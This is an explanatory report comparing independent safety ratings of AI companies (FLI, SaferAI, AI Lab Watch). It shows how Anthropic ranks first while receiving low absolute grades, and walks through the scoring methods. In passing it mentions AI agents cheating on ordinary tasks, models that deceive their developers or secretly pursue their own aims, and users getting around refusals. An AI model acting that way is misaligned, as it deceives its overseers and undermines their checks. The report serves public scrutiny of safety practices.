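# Independent safety ratings of AI companies and what they show about the company with the safety reputation

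## What are independent AI safety ratings, and what are they meant to check?

An independent AI safety rating is a grade or score that an outside group publishes for an AI company's safety practices. These raters look at things like how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it has promised to do if a test goes badly, who can stop a release, and how much of this it tells the public. Three raters have covered most of the leading developers since 2024: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. All three ranked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first but still gave it a low mark.

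Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety of any AI developer before any of these groups graded it. Readers can therefore use the ratings to compare its reputation with what outsiders can document.

### What outsiders have to go on

Outsiders can't observe much of what makes an AI developer careful or careless. This includes how hard staff push a model during testing before they conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability, how well engineers guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy), and whether an executive overrules the safety team the week before a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, and it names investment in the security of weights as a critical practice it cannot assess. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a company that publishes nothing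 about a safeguard may lack it or may have a good one it hasn't disclosed.

Companies mostly release their own documents, and the two that come up constantly are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its future models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents, which are how the company assesses risks, the thresholds at which it must act, the safeguards it will apply, when it would pause, and who decides. A system card, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes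 with a model on its tests, capabilities and safeguards.

The company writes both. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. They found that most companies qualify even serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would make it hard for a regulator to show that a company had broken its promise.

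Few people have time to read a dozen such policies, and fewer could judge them. Yet investors, regulators and firms that build products on someone else's model need some idea of how careful the developer is. Many rely on a company's reputation for safety instead of evidence about what it does. This makes some sense, because a reputation is easy to look up and usually has some basis in past conduct. But it can be wrong from the start, or become outdated without anyone noticing.

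### Where Anthropic's reputation comes from

Anthropic's reputation for safety has three main sources. First, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, presenting it as a developer that would put safety research first. Second, they made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Voronoi's *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*, a summary of an earlier Future of Life Institute (FLI) rating, lists this among the things that set Anthropic apart. Third, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of such a policy, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. According to Williams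 and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies followed, and such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

These facts about the company are some evidence of its founders' intentions, but poor evidence of how well it tested a particular recent model.

The later history of the RSP shows how a company's reputation can differ from the facts. In early versions, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a binding promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause so that Anthropic might lower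 its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the promise was firm. On 24 February 2026, it released version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment.

There is a case for the change. Williams and Freund disliked it at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they would rather a company admit its constraints than maintain a promise it will not honour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes the document as a "voluntary framework" that the company always intended to revise. Even so, somebody who formed a view of Anthropic in 2023 and never revisited it would still credit the company with a commitment that no longer exists.

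### Rank and grade

Suppose a teacher marks a chemistry exam for a class of twelve. The best pupil, Ines, gets a C+, and most of the others get a D or fail. Ines's parents can truthfully tell the family that she came top, even if the teacher rightly tells the school that nobody in the class is ready to handle strong acids alone.

Both statements describe the same exam. Ines's place in the class is her relative rank, and her C+ is an absolute grade, given against a fixed standard regardless of how her classmates score. Either can change without the other. If half the class stops working next term and Ines learns nothing new, her lead grows but her grade is still a C+. If she transfers to a stronger school, she may come eighth with the same C+. If she slips to a C, she can still come first, provided the others were far enough behind.

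A company's relative rank is its place among the AI companies that a rater chose to grade, and its absolute grade is its mark against the rater's standard. Which one matters depends on the decision. A buyer who must choose among several vendors has good reason to look at rank. A legislator who wants to know whether voluntary safety measures are enough needs the grade, because the best company in a careless industry might still be careless. Anyone who wants to know whether the leading developer could contain a dangerous model if it built one also needs the grade.

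Both the rank and the grade depend on the rater's choices. FLI graded six companies in 2024 and nine in 2026, so ranking first meant beating five companies in one year and eight in the other. An absolute grade depends on how strict the rater's standards are. FLI gives its reviewers grading scales based on "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", while SaferAI borrows its standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Those industries have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, grant that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. A low grade therefore doesn't show how much better a company could reasonably have done by now.

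Readers often see a company's rank without its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both Anthropic's first place and its modest grade in one sentence. But Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), although critical of military use of the company's models, opened by calling Anthropic the "safest AI company in the world," citing independent experts. Those experts had compared the practices of nine companies, and ranking first among them doesn't show that a company is the safest in the world.

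### The three raters

AI Lab Watch was the earliest of the three. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it alone, without funding or an organisation behind it. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes a list of actions that developers should take and an evaluation of some leading companies against it. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, released its first ratings in October 2024, and TIME reported them in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024). The FLI, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released its AI Safety Index (the FLI Index) that December. Researchers at Stanford had scored developers on transparency a year earlier, but transparency about a model is narrower than safety.

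| Rating | Who runs it | What it grades | Scale | First edition | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI Index | Future of Life Institute; a panel of outside experts sets the grades | Safety practices across six areas, from testing to governance | Letters, A+ to F | December 2024 | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | 0 to 100% | October 2024 | July 2026 |
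| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Actions to prevent catastrophe, as far as public information shows them | 0 to 100% | April 2024 | September 2025, when maintenance stopped |

The raters use different scales, so one rater's percentage should not be converted into another's letter grade. A SaferAI score of 0% on a criterion means that the company's framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means exemplary treatment, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained. An FLI letter is an average of expert judgments. When Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and called the site mostly a collection of information.

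Two kinds of work resemble these ratings but have a different purpose. METR, the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have analysed what safety frameworks contain without scoring them. Other groups test the models themselves. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, publicly records how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with a separate report for each model. Such tests give direct evidence of behaviour, unlike a reading of policy documents. But the raters mostly want to know whether the company would notice a dangerous ability in its next model and whether anyone there has the authority to hold that model back, and a test of the current model doesn't show either. The FLI Index includes some model test results in one of its six areas.

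The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) aimed in part to help the public "discern genuine safety measures from empty claims". SaferAI, in a statement that appears in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, wants to make the private companies that shape AI more accountable. Stelling and colleagues explain how a grade might do that. A public score can affect whom a company manages to hire and how regulators treat it. A detailed score can direct its staff to specific gaps. Rivals also find it hard to dismiss a practice as impractical when one company has already adopted it. Most of this pressure works by changing, or threatening to change, a company's reputation.

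### When a rating counts as a check

A safety rating checks a company's reputation only if it is based on evidence other than that reputation, could have been unfavorable to the company, and reaches the people who rely on the reputation.

A safety rating needs evidence separate from the company's reputation. If reviewers give Anthropic a good grade because it is known for being careful, they have only restated its reputation. Some overlap is harder to avoid. Anthropic's legal structure helped build its reputation, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rightly consider company structure too. But when a rating and a reputation draw on the same fact, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from sources the company does not control, such as outside testers, former employees and investigative reporters. FLI uses some of these, but it also states that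 it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

A rating can count against a company only if the rater's method allows that result. Someone who graded every developer by its resemblance to the RSP would always rank Anthropic first. This worry is partly justified, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Anthropic, having written the first one, strongly influenced common ideas of what a good framework looks like. SaferAI reduces the problem by using standards from older industries. The low marks are also reassuring, because a rater who merely echoed Anthropic's reputation would have had no reason to grade it poorly. They are not conclusive, because a very strict rater would give low marks even to careful companies. A grade that fell after a company weakened its policy, and rose after the company improved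 it, would be stronger evidence that the rating depends on conduct.

The ratings have reached different audiences. Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch on forums where most readers already followed AI safety closely, so a procurement officer who has heard that Anthropic is the responsible choice was unlikely to see it there. The Future of Life Institute has had a much wider audience, and lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the December 2025 edition of its ratings. But readers who learn only that Anthropic came first will probably trust the company more than before. They also need the grade, which could correct an inflated reputation. Some reporters did convey what the grades showed. In July 2025 Semafor told its readers that AI companies were nowhere near having strong risk management, "even the ones touting AI safety like Anthropic".

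## How does the Future of Life Institute grade companies, and what has it given Anthropic?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has ranked Anthropic first in all four editions of its AI Safety Index, but has never given it more than a C+. In July 2026 Anthropic got a C+, or 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Outside experts set the grades, but FLI's staff select and arrange the evidence they use, and FLI averages the experts' letter grades into a single number.

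### How FLI produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chooses which companies to grade. For the July 2026 edition, it started from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether a company was still investing in the most capable models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in the first two editions). DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily.

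FLI assesses companies using 37 indicators, each covering a single practice, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains, and a company gets one grade in each.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | How the company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities, and what part outsiders play |
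| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarks on AI-made content, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible |
| Existential safety | 4 | Preparation for AI systems that could escape human control, including research and internal monitoring |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers |
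| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary codes, incident reports, lobbying |

For the July 2026 edition, FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June. Most of it came from the companies' own system cards, research papers and policies. Staff also used journalists' reporting and benchmark results from groups such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. On 20 April they emailed the companies a 35-question survey on topics that companies publish little about. Nearly half of the questions covered whistleblowing policies. Others covered the company's relationship with its outside testers, including any payments between them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. xAI had responded for every previous edition of the Index.

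The staff arrange this material in grading sheets, which are long tables with a column for each company. The material is uneven across companies. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic's entry summarises what the company reported about its model Claude Opus 4.7: its conclusion about the risk, its reasons, and five kinds of test. In one test, nine experts in biology and two in chemistry tried to get dangerous help from the model. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are all "Not Mentioned". The sheets also describe the relevant Chinese rules, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and several American state laws, so that reviewers can take each company's legal setting into account.

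On 3 June FLI sent the sheets to seven reviewers. All of them volunteered, according to FLI's two-page summary. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng are academics who work on AI itself. Robert Trager studies the international governance of AI at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for regulation. Each reviewer gives every company one letter grade in each domain within their expertise.

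Reviewers don't grade the indicators one by one, and FLI doesn't specify how to weight them. One reviewer may base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure, and another mainly on how it treats whistleblowers. The July 2025 edition quotes a reviewer who gave extra weight to the parts of a safety framework that deal with safeguards and authority, reasoning that a good understanding of risk counts for little if nobody has the power to act on it.

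Each sheet also includes a scale that explains the letters. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reproduces the scale that reviewers used for risk assessment in the first edition. A company gets an F if it has not seriously engaged in risk assessment, a D if its assessments are too weak to show how large the risks are, and a C for a serious effort "with notable limitations". A B requires very rigorous testing in every area of risk, using the best available methods and some form of outside assurance. An A requires a detailed understanding of all the risks from the company's systems, including how likely they are. Anthropic got a C+ for risk assessment in that edition, which means reviewers saw real work with clear gaps.

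FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the total. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

### Working out the score

FLI turns letters into numbers with the scale that American universities use for grade point averages. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. Anthropic's grades for July 2026 convert as follows:

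| Domain | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |
| **Average** | | **2.55** |

FLI published a total of 2.66, which is 0.11 higher, probably because it calculates the total from the domain scores, while the letters are rounded versions of those scores. The July 2026 report leaves out the domain scores, but earlier reports include them, and their averages match the published totals. In December 2025, FLI gave Anthropic 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average 2.67, the same as the published total.

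FLI doesn't explain how it turns scores into letters, but its earlier reports make it fairly clear that it rounds down, so a company gets a letter only when its score reaches that letter's full value. In July 2025, OpenAI got an F for existential safety with a score of 0.67, just below the 0.7 that a D- is worth. Meta got a D+ (1.3) for current harms with a score of 1.65, although that was much closer to a C- (1.7). The July 2026 grades fit the same rule, since the average of the letters is lower than the published total for all nine companies. If FLI still rounds down, Anthropic's six letters are compatible with any total from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

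Because of this rounding, Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 in 2026. It came about as close in both 2025 editions, with 2.64 and 2.67. Scoring about a quarter of a point higher in a single domain would have earned it a B- in 2026. If five reviewers graded that domain, one of them could have raised its score that much by giving a B+ instead of a C.

OpenAI's score also fell below a grade boundary, from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Its grade dropped from C+ to C, and FLI's scorecard marks the fall with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. A reader who saw only the letter grades would conclude that only OpenAI had got worse.

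FLI's own July 2026 report does not apply this change consistently. Its paragraph on overall rankings still gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+, and it says that no company "exceeds C-" in existential safety, when the best grade in that domain was a D+. The scorecard is the better source for quoting the Index, preferably with the score along with the letter.

The total also depends on FLI's decision to count every domain equally. The four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. In December 2025, Anthropic would have averaged 2.96 (a B-) without existential safety and 2.46 (a C+) without information sharing. It would have come first either way.

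### The grades in all four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

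Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition, but Anthropic's lead has shrunk. It led Google DeepMind by 0.58 points in the first edition and OpenAI by 0.54 in the second. In the last two editions, it led OpenAI by 0.36 and 0.38.

The domain grades vary much more than the totals. In July 2026, FLI published only letter grades for the domains, so the last column has no scores.

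| Domain | Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.5) | B (3.18) | C+ |
| | OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.2) | B (3.00) | C+ |
| | Google DeepMind | C (2.10) | C- (1.8) | C+ (2.68) | C+ |
| Current harms | Anthropic | B- (2.83) | B- (2.8) | C+ (2.43) | B- |
| | OpenAI | D+ (1.68) | B (3.0) | C- (1.77) | C |
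| | Google DeepMind | C+ (2.50) | C+ (2.5) | C (2.10) | C |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic | D+ (1.67) | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| | OpenAI | D- (0.90) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| | Google DeepMind | D- (0.80) | D+ (1.5) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Existential safety | Anthropic | D+ (1.57) | D (1.0) | D (1.22) | D+ |
| | OpenAI | D- (0.93) | F (0.67) | D (1.00) | D+ |
| | Google DeepMind | D (1.10) | D- (0.77) | D (1.15) | D |
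| Governance and accountability | Anthropic | C+ (2.42) | A- (3.7) | B- (2.82) | B |
| | OpenAI | D+ (1.43) | C- (1.7) | C+ (2.54) | C |
| | Google DeepMind | D+ (1.68) | D (1.0) | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Information sharing | Anthropic | D+ (1.63) | A- (3.7) | A- (3.74) | B+ |
| | OpenAI | D- (0.88) | B (3.0) | B (3.00) | B- |
| | Google DeepMind | D (1.13) | B (3.0) | C (2.28) | B- |

Anthropic's total rose by half a point between the first two editions and has barely moved since, partly because gains in some areas happened to offset losses in others. Between July and December 2025, its score rose by 0.68 for risk assessment and 0.50 for safety frameworks, but fell by 0.88 for governance and 0.37 for current harms. Its total rose by 0.03.

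Some of the changes in Anthropic's grades reflect its own actions. It had been the only company in the Index that did not train its models on users' conversations by default. It dropped that policy in August 2025, and FLI names the change as one reason for the lower score on current harms. Other grade changes have more to do with how FLI organized the Index. In July 2025, FLI counted lobbying under governance, and the panel gave it considerable weight. Reviewers credited Anthropic with partly endorsing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and with opposing a federal move to override state laws. By December, FLI had moved lobbying to information sharing. Governance then consisted of company structure and whistleblowing, and Anthropic had not yet published a whistleblowing policy.

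### Where other companies did better

The December 2025 edition was the only one in which Anthropic had the best score in every domain. It beat OpenAI by only 0.10 on safety frameworks and Google DeepMind by only 0.07 on existential safety.

In December 2024, Anthropic scored 1.63 on what FLI then called transparency and communication, behind xAI (2.23) and Zhipu AI (2.17), which both had much lower overall scores. Reviewers liked xAI's support for SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lobbied against. FLI's survey probably mattered too. xAI and Zhipu AI answered it, while Anthropic only pointed FLI to material that was already public, and FLI took one grade step off companies that did not engage. If FLI applied this penalty to Anthropic, and a step is the distance between neighbouring grades such as D+ and C-, Anthropic would have scored about 2.0 without it and still come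 third.

OpenAI led on current harms in July 2025, scoring 3.0 to Anthropic's 2.8. Reviewers noted that both companies had made their models somewhat harder to manipulate, but FLI gives no specific reason for OpenAI's lead. Five months later, OpenAI had lost the lead and its score had fallen to 1.77.

In July 2026, OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment. All three leading companies got a C+ in this domain, but FLI put OpenAI first for its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own or might secretly pursue its own aims. Without the domain scores, readers can't tell how close OpenAI and Anthropic were, but if FLI still rounds down, both scored at least 2.3 and less than 2.7.

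### What put Anthropic first

The source of Anthropic's lead varied between editions. In July 2025, about three-fifths of its advantage over OpenAI came from governance, where Anthropic scored 3.7 and OpenAI 1.7. Reviewers credited Anthropic for being a public benefit corporation and for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to reduce the influence of short-term profit. OpenAI was then planning to move away from its original nonprofit structure, and reviewers also marked it down for lobbying against safety laws.

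By December 2025 that gap had mostly closed. OpenAI had completed its restructuring, and one reviewer thought the result "far better than expected" because the nonprofit kept significant control. About two-thirds of Anthropic's lead now came from information sharing and current harms. Anthropic had published its models' system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything). It had also signed the European Union's code of practice, reported on its safety practices under a voluntary G7 scheme, and endorsed California's SB 53. On current harms, its models scored best on the safety benchmarks FLI uses.

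In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tied on letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, though Anthropic must have been slightly ahead in existential safety, because FLI said it led five domains. Anthropic's clearest advantage was again in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C. Both companies had by then published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy and cited the alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. In information sharing, Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a specification but no system prompts.

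Research also helped Anthropic. In July 2025 a reviewer called its work on models that deceive their developers "world-leading" and said it made the company's commitment to detecting such behaviour more credible. FLI counts this kind of research under existential safety, where Anthropic has had the best score in every edition, but never higher than a D+. The research has therefore helped its rank more than its grade.

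Anthropic's safety framework has been a more consistent strength. In 2024, when three of the six companies had published a framework, reviewers found Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the most comprehensive. In 2026, when five of the nine had published one, reviewers found the RSP the most detailed.

Most of these reasons are about what Anthropic publishes and how it is organised. The benchmark results are an exception, because outside groups designed those tests and any company's model can fail them.

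### A higher grade for a weaker promise

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP and dropped its commitment to pause. The reviewers knew about this change, and one wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. Google DeepMind, which according to reviewers had also abandoned its pause commitments, fell from C+ to C. OpenAI had also weakened its commitments, but its grade stayed at C+.

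Anthropic's grade rose when one would expect a rating based on conduct to fall, but the increase may have been tiny. Anthropic scored 2.65 in December 2025, and a B- starts at 2.7, so its score could have risen by anywhere from 0.05 to about 0.35 to earn a B-. It is also impossible to tell how the critical reviewer graded Anthropic, or whether more generous colleagues outvoted them.

Another explanation lies in the domain's indicators, which cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds for action, what safeguards it applies, and who is responsible. A company can do better on all four while promising less. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its definitions and threat modelling, for naming an officer responsible for the policy, and for providing for outsiders to check whether the company follows its own procedures and to review its risk reports. These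 are improvements in how a framework works, even if the company has more freedom to carry on when a model looks dangerous.

FLI's original list of indicators would have drawn more attention to the withdrawn promise. In December 2024, this domain had eight indicators, including one on the conditions under which a company would pause and one on whether it followed its framework. The governance domain had another on compliance with public commitments. In July 2025, FLI adopted four broader headings from SaferAI, and none of those three indicators remained as a separate item. Reviewers may still lower a company's grade for withdrawing a promise, but each decides by how much.

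### How far the editions can be compared

FLI says it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time. They were largely stable across the last three editions, but not between the first and the second, when Anthropic's total made its only big jump.

Information sharing accounts for 0.35 of the 0.51 points that Anthropic gained between those two editions. Anthropic's score in that domain rose from 1.63 to 3.7, while OpenAI's rose from 0.88 to 3.0 and Google DeepMind's from 1.13 to 3.0. It is unlikely that all three companies became about two grade points more open in seven months. FLI had also rebuilt the domain. It moved lobbying to governance, where it counted against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, added items on system prompts, behaviour specifications and incident reports, and made the survey one indicator among several. Anthropic got an A- for information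 sharing in July 2025 without answering the survey.

Later changes were smaller, but they could affect grades in individual domains. In December 2025, FLI removed two tests of how well models resist manipulation, because it could not repeat them on newer models, and replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI's score for current harms fell by more than a point in that edition. The new tests may explain part of the drop, and part may reflect reviewers' concern about users who suffered psychosis or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In July 2026, FLI added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B-, even though reviewers criticised its military work.

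The reviewers changed as well. Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur have graded every edition. Yoshua Bengio graded only the first, then withdrew for lack of time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined for the two 2025 editions, Li and Zeng joined in December 2025, and Trager joined in July 2026. Jessica Newman graded the first three editions but not the fourth. FLI doesn't publish individual grades, so readers can't track only the four who graded every edition, and a change in a company's score may come from a change in the company, the evidence or the panel.

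Risk assessment is a good place to look for the effect of the panel, because its six indicators stayed the same through the last three editions. Between July and December 2025, the score in this domain rose for all seven companies that FLI graded both times. Some had done more, such as xAI and Z.ai, which disclosed more about their testing. But DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 1.00 even though FLI was still urging it to publish a basic risk-assessment process. Anthropic's rose from 2.5 to 3.18 even though FLI criticised it in the same edition for leaving out a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Seven months later, DeepSeek was back to an F and Anthropic to a C+. The December panel seems to have graded more generously, perhaps partly because FLI had begun to supply background on Chinese regulation.

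Small differences between editions therefore mean very little. Anthropic's scores of 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 are not good evidence that its safety practices improved in 2025 and slipped in 2026, or even that they stayed the same. Comparisons within one edition are safer, because the companies face the same indicators and largely the same reviewers. Anthropic also ranked first with four different panels and four different lists of indicators, so its position doesn't depend on any one reviewer or indicator. The four assessments weren't independent, though, because four people served on every panel and FLI assembled the evidence each time.

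The July 2026 edition appears to be the latest, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still showed the July grades on its index page on 17 November 2026. FLI describes the Index as biannual and has published each edition in July or December. The July grades leave out anything that happened after 3 June. For Anthropic, the evidence on risk assessment concerns Claude Opus 4.7, but the company released a newer model, Fable 5, to the public in June, before FLI published the grades.

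## How does SaferAI score the safety policies that companies publish?

SaferAI scores one document from each company, its safety framework, against 65 criteria. In its largest study, Anthropic scored 34%, the highest of twelve companies, and OpenAI came second with 33%. Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes every individual mark, with the quotations and reasoning behind it, so readers can recalculate the totals.

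### What SaferAI reads

Stelling and colleagues released the study in December 2025 and revised it in spring 2026. They scored the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to publish a safety framework. The twelve were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, the Korean company Naver, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the promise but had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. None of these eight companies has a score, so a company can avoid a low mark by publishing nothing.

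The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

The researchers scored only the companies' frameworks and ignored system cards, research papers and everything else the companies had published. They argue that a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish much more than small ones, which would have given them an advantage. In 2022, Anthropic described its work on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. But its framework doesn't commit to the practice, so Anthropic got 0% for identifying unknown risks.

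This narrow scope makes the scores easier to check, although they measure what a company has written and not what it does.

### Where the criteria come from

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, and several colleagues had already proposed what a good framework should contain. They combined methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking with newer practices from the AI industry. Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal into 65 criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

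Suppose a company worries that a future model could break into well-defended corporate networks. For risk identification, SaferAI checks whether the company's framework covers this danger, whether it describes the steps an attacker could take to cause damage with the model, and whether the company also looks for dangers it hasn't thought of yet.

For risk analysis, the most technical dimension, the company should first state its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. One example in the study is a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. The company should then set thresholds in pairs. One is for a "key risk indicator", which measures how dangerous the model has become, usually by what it can do. The other is for a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often users get around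 the model's refusals. If the model crosses the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second. The company should explain why this would keep the risk within its tolerance, and commit to pausing if its safeguards fall short.

Risk treatment covers safeguards, including security for the model's weights, measures against misuse, and evidence that a very capable model won't cause harm of its own accord. SaferAI also checks how the company would find out that a safeguard had stopped working. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who audits the result.

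SaferAI calls this standard aspirational, and no company meets much of it. For example, none scored above 10% on setting numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse.

### How a passage earns its mark

Each criterion has a checklist, and the researchers compare the framework's text with it. They then choose one of seven marks.

| Mark | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
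| 10% | A bare reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Signs that the company has started to think about it |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Exemplary treatment in every respect |

The steps are smaller at both ends of the scale because the researchers thought telling silence from a passing mention needed more precision than telling middling answers apart. One researcher gave the first marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks for consistency across companies.

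One governance criterion asks whether the company has an executive risk officer, a post with a long history in banking and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Anthropic got 75%, losing points because the framework doesn't make clear whether the officer makes decisions about risk or checks the people who do. Other high-risk industries separate these roles so that commercial pressure is less likely to override safety. G42 and Cohere each got 25%, G42 for its Chief Responsible AI Officer and Cohere because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to its chief scientist. The other nine companies got 0%.

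OpenAI is one of those nine, but despite its 0%, it does have people who oversee risk. It got 90% on a related criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Anthropic got 10% on that criterion because it has no such standing committee. SaferAI wants a company to have both an officer and a committee, so OpenAI gained marks for its committee and Anthropic for its officer.

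Companies also get a lower mark for writing "we may consider" than for "we will". In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would update its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, as its tests and understanding of threats changed. In the next version, it said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's mark for monitoring its safeguards, but at 75% it was still the highest of the twelve, because Google DeepMind was the most explicit about doing such monitoring at all.

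xAI lost marks on more criteria. Its draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, from August, says only that xAI may show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications.

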